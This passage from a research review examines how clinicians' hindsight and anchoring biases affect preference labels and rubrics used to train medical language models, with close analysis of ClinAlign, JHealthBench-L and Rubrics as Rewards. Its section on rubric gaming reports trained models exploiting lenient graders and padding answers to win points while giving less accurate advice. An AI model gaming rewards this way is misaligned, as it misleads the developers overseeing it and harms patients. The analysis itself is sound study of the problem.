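The severity of harm also affects how people judge care. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a study by Caplan in which reviewers more often judged care inadequate when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary. *Investigators are human too* reports that people who investigate hospital incidents held staff more responsible as the harm became more severe, but did not rate the incidents as more avoidable. Zwaan and colleagues similarly found that physicians see more biases in a diagnosis that proved wrong.

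Reviewers with this bias would err in the same direction, because knowing about the harm pushes them all towards blame. Suppose a patient's cough turned out to be lung cancer, though nothing in the conversation suggested it. Reviewers who know the diagnosis may all penalise an answer that did not recommend a scan. A model trained on their labels could learn to recommend scans for ordinary coughs. Cases that end badly also attract more reviews, which would make the effect larger.

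Knowing the outcome can bias a judgment of whether an answer was reasonable, so the person making that judgment should not see it. One person can establish from the records what the patient had, while another judges the answer using only what was known at the time. This separation keeps the outcome hidden from the second person, but it does not prevent anchoring.

A developer can still use outcomes to check such labels in bulk, much as Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked physicians' decisions. Suppose reviewers who do not know the outcomes approve 1,000 answers that advise breathless patients to stay at home, intending to accept at most a 1% risk of a clot. No more than about 10 of those patients should then have one. If the records show that 40 did, the reviewers are underestimating the risk, and the developer has learned this without asking anyone to judge a case in hindsight.

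## Structured rubrics and guided reflection

Most medical answers have no patient outcome to check them against, so developers also try to prevent reviewers' errors by changing the task. They can replace the choice between two answers with a rubric of separate checks, or give reviewers a procedure to follow, such as listing alternative diagnoses before deciding.

### From one impression to separate checks

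A lung specialist comparing answer A, which accepts a diagnosis of heart failure, with answer B, which recommends ruling out a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), might choose A after reading only its first paragraph. A rubric with the criterion "advises a same-day check for pulmonary embolism" makes the specialist look for that advice, which A lacks. Such a criterion should reduce premature closure, because the specialist has to keep reading, and make omissions easier to notice. It should also limit the influence of length and bold text, which earn no points unless a criterion mentions them. These benefits are plausible, but researchers have mostly compared the performance of models trained with rubrics rather than the errors of clinicians who use them.

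All of this depends on the rubric writer having thought of an embolism. A specialist who has anchored on heart failure will write criteria about diuretics, salt and daily weighing, which will then apply to every answer. Suppose 70% of specialists would anchor on heart failure in this case. If ten specialists each compared a different pair of answers, about three would look for an embolism, and the labels would conflict. If one specialist writes the rubric instead, there is a 70% chance that all 20 answers are scored without regard to the embolism. Over many cases the average error is the same, but the developer no longer sees the disagreement that could have revealed a problem.

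A rubric is easier to repair, though, because a colleague who notices the gap can add one line and correct every score. A stored preference for A contains much less information for making such a correction, and the adjusted ranking in the MOOVE audit was limited to a recount of votes using the same clinicians' scores.

A rubric author anchored on heart failure may also award points for naming it, explaining it and treating it, so one mistake counts three times. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians merged or split criteria that depended on one another, so that no medical claim scored twice. This limits how much an anchoring error affects the score, but doesn't reveal the error. Separate criteria don't guarantee agreement either. In HealthBench, the criterion being judged explained only a few per cent of the variation in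 whether physicians disagreed.

### How ClinAlign made its rubrics

ClinAlign, published in February 2026, describes in detail how clinicians prepared rubrics for training. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 medical questions from public collections of chatbot conversations, each with two answers and an ordinary user's preference between them. Three physicians from a group of 111 then labeled each pair again. All three chose the same answer in 55.2% of pairs, and kappa was 0.47. The physicians agreed with one another more than with the original users.

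Those two figures aren't quite consistent. If 55.2% of the choices were unanimous and the rest split two to one, any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. With two options that everyone uses at similar rates, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa could be at most 0.40. The physicians may have had a third option, such as a tie.

If the physicians' errors were independent, this much agreement would mean that each physician was right about 82% of the time and the majority about 91%. Roughly 600 rubrics would then have started from the worse answer, and the number would be higher if the physicians tended to make the same errors.

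GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question from the majority's choice. One physician revised each draft and another audited it. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. The physicians accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 9.3% in the third.

The physicians worked 632 hours, or about 5.4 minutes per question. If that includes the preference labels, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks per question (three choices, then 1.34 rounds of revision and audit), at just under a minute each. That is very little time to read a question and up to 20 criteria, let alone think of a missing criterion.

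Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, by reinforcement learning. It generated eight answers to each question, and a larger model scored them against the rubric. Qwen's score on HealthBench Hard, the subset of difficult conversations, rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. The last two columns below come from a different test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
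|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written by GPT-5.1 from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

The unrevised drafts account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained on HealthBench Hard. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points there, which could easily be noise between training runs, and 4.1 points on the full benchmark. On safety and ethics, the model trained on the revised rubrics scored 3.6 points lower. But even the drafts reflected physicians' judgment, because GPT-5.1 was given their choice of answer. Lyu and colleagues did not test rubrics that physicians wrote from scratch.

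The general principles in the last row came from grouping similar criteria across the rubrics and summarising each group. Physicians then refined the summaries into 119 principles. GPT-5.1 used these to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions, and the small model's score on HealthBench Hard reached 27.2%. Because this procedure keeps criteria that recur, it probably filters out one physician's odd criterion, but it would also keep an error that many physicians share and spread it to thousands of new questions.

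HealthBench can't show whether that happened, because physicians also wrote its criteria and may make the same errors. The rise from 5.2% to 22.9% is good evidence that the model learned to give answers that physicians' criteria reward, but it is little help in judging whether the model anchors less.

### Whether the draft anchors the physicians

ClinAlign's physicians read GPT-5.1's criteria before writing any of their own, so the draft may have anchored them. The high acceptance rate doesn't show whether this happened, because either good drafts or uncritical reviewers would produce it.

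Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) identified this risk in *JHealthBench-L* and tried to reduce it. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. For each criterion, a specialist could keep a literal translation, adopt a draft by GPT-5.5 or write a new version. Specialists adopted the draft for 80.7% of the criteria and wrote new versions for 4.4%. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion without knowing where it came from, and both approved 93.6%. Reviewers flagged 5.0% of the adopted drafts, 6.7% of the specialists' own versions and 14.1% of the literal translations.

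The drafts therefore held up well, although the specialists wrote only 45 criteria themselves, and those may have been the hardest. The list could still have anchored the reviewers, because they read each criterion even though they weren't told who wrote it. Only 10 of the 1,022 criteria in the final benchmark were new. The task was to adapt an existing rubric, so few additions were expected, but the figure doesn't show that physicians who check a list will notice what is missing from it.

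More than a third of the problems the reviewers corrected came from HealthBench itself. One original criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. These look more like slips and poor coordination than reasoning errors, but a model trained on them would still receive the wrong reward.

In an experiment outside medicine, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, directly measured the influence of suggestions on 410 online workers who labeled themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, a majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 81–87% when shown those labels as suggestions. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Scored against the majority's labels, GPT-4's accuracy appeared to rise from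 0.47 to 0.79 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), although its labels had not changed. Physicians judging medical facts are probably harder to sway than online workers judging ambiguous themes.

Several medical projects use a similar method. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a Chinese medical model, reports that model-written rubrics sometimes missed core points, so experts selected and weighted criteria from a larger model-generated pool. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, a model drafts the criteria from the original physician's reply, so they could carry over the diagnosis that physician anchored on. Reviewing physicians can report missing criteria until they are satisfied. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each proposed criterion, and at least two must approve it. If two of the three have anchored on heart failure, they could reject the embolism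 criterion as irrelevant.

A developer could test whether drafts narrow physicians' thinking by having some physicians write criteria without a draft. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which clinicians and a model use the same case material to write rubrics independently. If the physicians working without a draft include dangers that those revising one leave out, the draft is probably the cause of the omission.

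### Rubrics as training rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of reward by training a model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others. In each version below, a model grader gave every answer a single score from 1 to 10, and only the material shown to the grader differed.

| What the grader received besides the question and answer | Score on the test questions |
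|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Even a rubric written without clinician input helped a great deal, and basing it on a reference answer added another 3.9 points. Physicians' own rubrics did about as well as the model's best ones. So developers may save physicians' time by asking them for a good reference answer instead of a full rubric. But an error in that answer would probably carry over into the criteria, and a second physician might never see it.

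In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues report a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over using the grader's score alone. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so part of that gain may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly rather than from better answers.

### How models game a rubric

Later work suggests that this is a serious concern. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They then had three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these new credits, weighted by points, early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader in training, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading mistakes were giving credit when an answer met only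 half of a two-part requirement or only implied what was required.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that a grader had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, and the grader accepted an answer that said only that guidelines differ by region. A lenient grader could similarly accept "other causes are possible" as advice to check for a clot, so a rubric may fail to reward the right answer even if its author remembered embolism.

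Better grading solves only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions if given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% concerned false or unwanted content. ClinAlign's drafting instructions also called for criteria in "positive, additive form", which could create the same imbalance. All of these judges were language models, so clinicians might have preferred different answers.

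*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers after rubric training to the way rubrics add up points. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the consensus criteria for that case.

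The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Adding a relevant term to an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. By the same logic, an answer that omits the check for a clot can recover the lost points by adding advice on salt and daily weighing.

As a remedy, the criteria were grouped so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group. This raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 34.9 without changing the wording. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that cancels its points raised the score to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped.

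Grouping could make an anchored rubric worse, however. If "names heart failure as the likely cause" is in the same group as "advises when to seek emergency care", an answer that rightly questions heart failure loses the points for both. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, but this would not remove the anchor if all the criteria assume heart failure.

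Rubric gaming also makes clinicians' errors harder to trace. A model trained on rubrics may fail to mention embolism because the clinician who wrote the rubric anchored on another diagnosis, because the grader was lenient, or because other advice earned more points. A developer would have to read the rubric and regrade the answers to find out which.

### Committing to an answer first

Developers can also guide the reviewer's reasoning without changing the task. A simple method is to have reviewers record their own diagnosis or preferred advice before they see a model's answer. The evidence mainly concerns diagnosis. In the skin-condition experiment, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

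Researchers have used the method in labelling, though not to label medical advice. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies short texts by author, annotators labelled each text before seeing the model's label, to guard against anchoring. The model's labels then helped to catch some examples that people had overlooked, so a developer can keep this benefit without showing the model's suggestion first.

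The model can still influence the final label when reviewers commit to an answer first, as the experiment with school students and knee X-rays showed. But the developer has both the initial and final answers on record and can measure the change.

The method also doesn't protect against a misleading case summary, because the reviewer reads the summary before writing down a diagnosis. It might even make the resulting error harder to correct, since a specialist who has written "heart failure" may feel bound to defend it when answer B suggests a clot. In the experiment with family physicians, those who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it, although nobody has shown that writing a diagnosis down makes reviewers more certain.

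### Listing alternatives and using checklists

A reviewer who has to name other possible diagnoses might think of the embolism. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness. One group had no aid, and another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a checklist of 17 diagnoses, which included the correct one for only half the patients. The researchers warned this group that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

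| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Listing alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Listing alternatives, checklist includes the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Listing alternatives, checklist lacks the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

Listing alternatives had no significant effect on accuracy. The checklist helped greatly when it included the correct diagnosis. When it omitted that diagnosis, accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower than with no aid (adjusted estimate −3 points, 95% confidence interval −15 to 9). Students did not order more tests or more relevant ones in any group.

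These results suggest that a checklist is worth using if it is reasonably complete. A list with the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 points after adjustment. Even if a list without it lowered accuracy by 15 points, the worst case in the confidence interval, checklists would improve accuracy overall as long as they included the correct diagnosis more than about 40% of the time.

Students were significantly more confident with a checklist even when it lacked the correct diagnosis, so a developer who gives more weight to confident reviewers could favour wrong labels. Reviewers who use the same checklist may also all overlook a disease that it omits.

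The evidence for general advice to think again is weaker. Part of the gain from structured reflection in the 2010 experiment on availability bias may have come from attempting the same cases a second time. Kämmer and colleagues also cite a later study in which guided reflection had no effect on medical students' accuracy. They conclude that reminders about particular diseases work better than general instructions to avoid bias, which fits the evidence that knowledge protects against misleading cases.

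Nudges are a lighter kind of aid. They change how people encounter a choice without removing any options. A 2026 randomised trial tested whether nudges reduce automation bias in 72 physicians who used a language model for diagnosis. Judging a model's advice, as these physicians had to, is closer to a reviewer's work than diagnosing a patient alone. Even so, a nudge that helps a physician reach a diagnosis might not help one who is comparing two answers or writing criteria.

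Checklists, forced alternatives and nudges all come from research on diagnosis, and none of these experiments measured effects on training labels. A checklist would be most useful to try when clinicians write rubrics, because a disease forgotten at that stage affects every answer scored with the rubric. A developer could give half of the clinicians a list of dangerous causes of the patient's main symptom, then count how many rubrics in each half require a check that the patient turned out to need.
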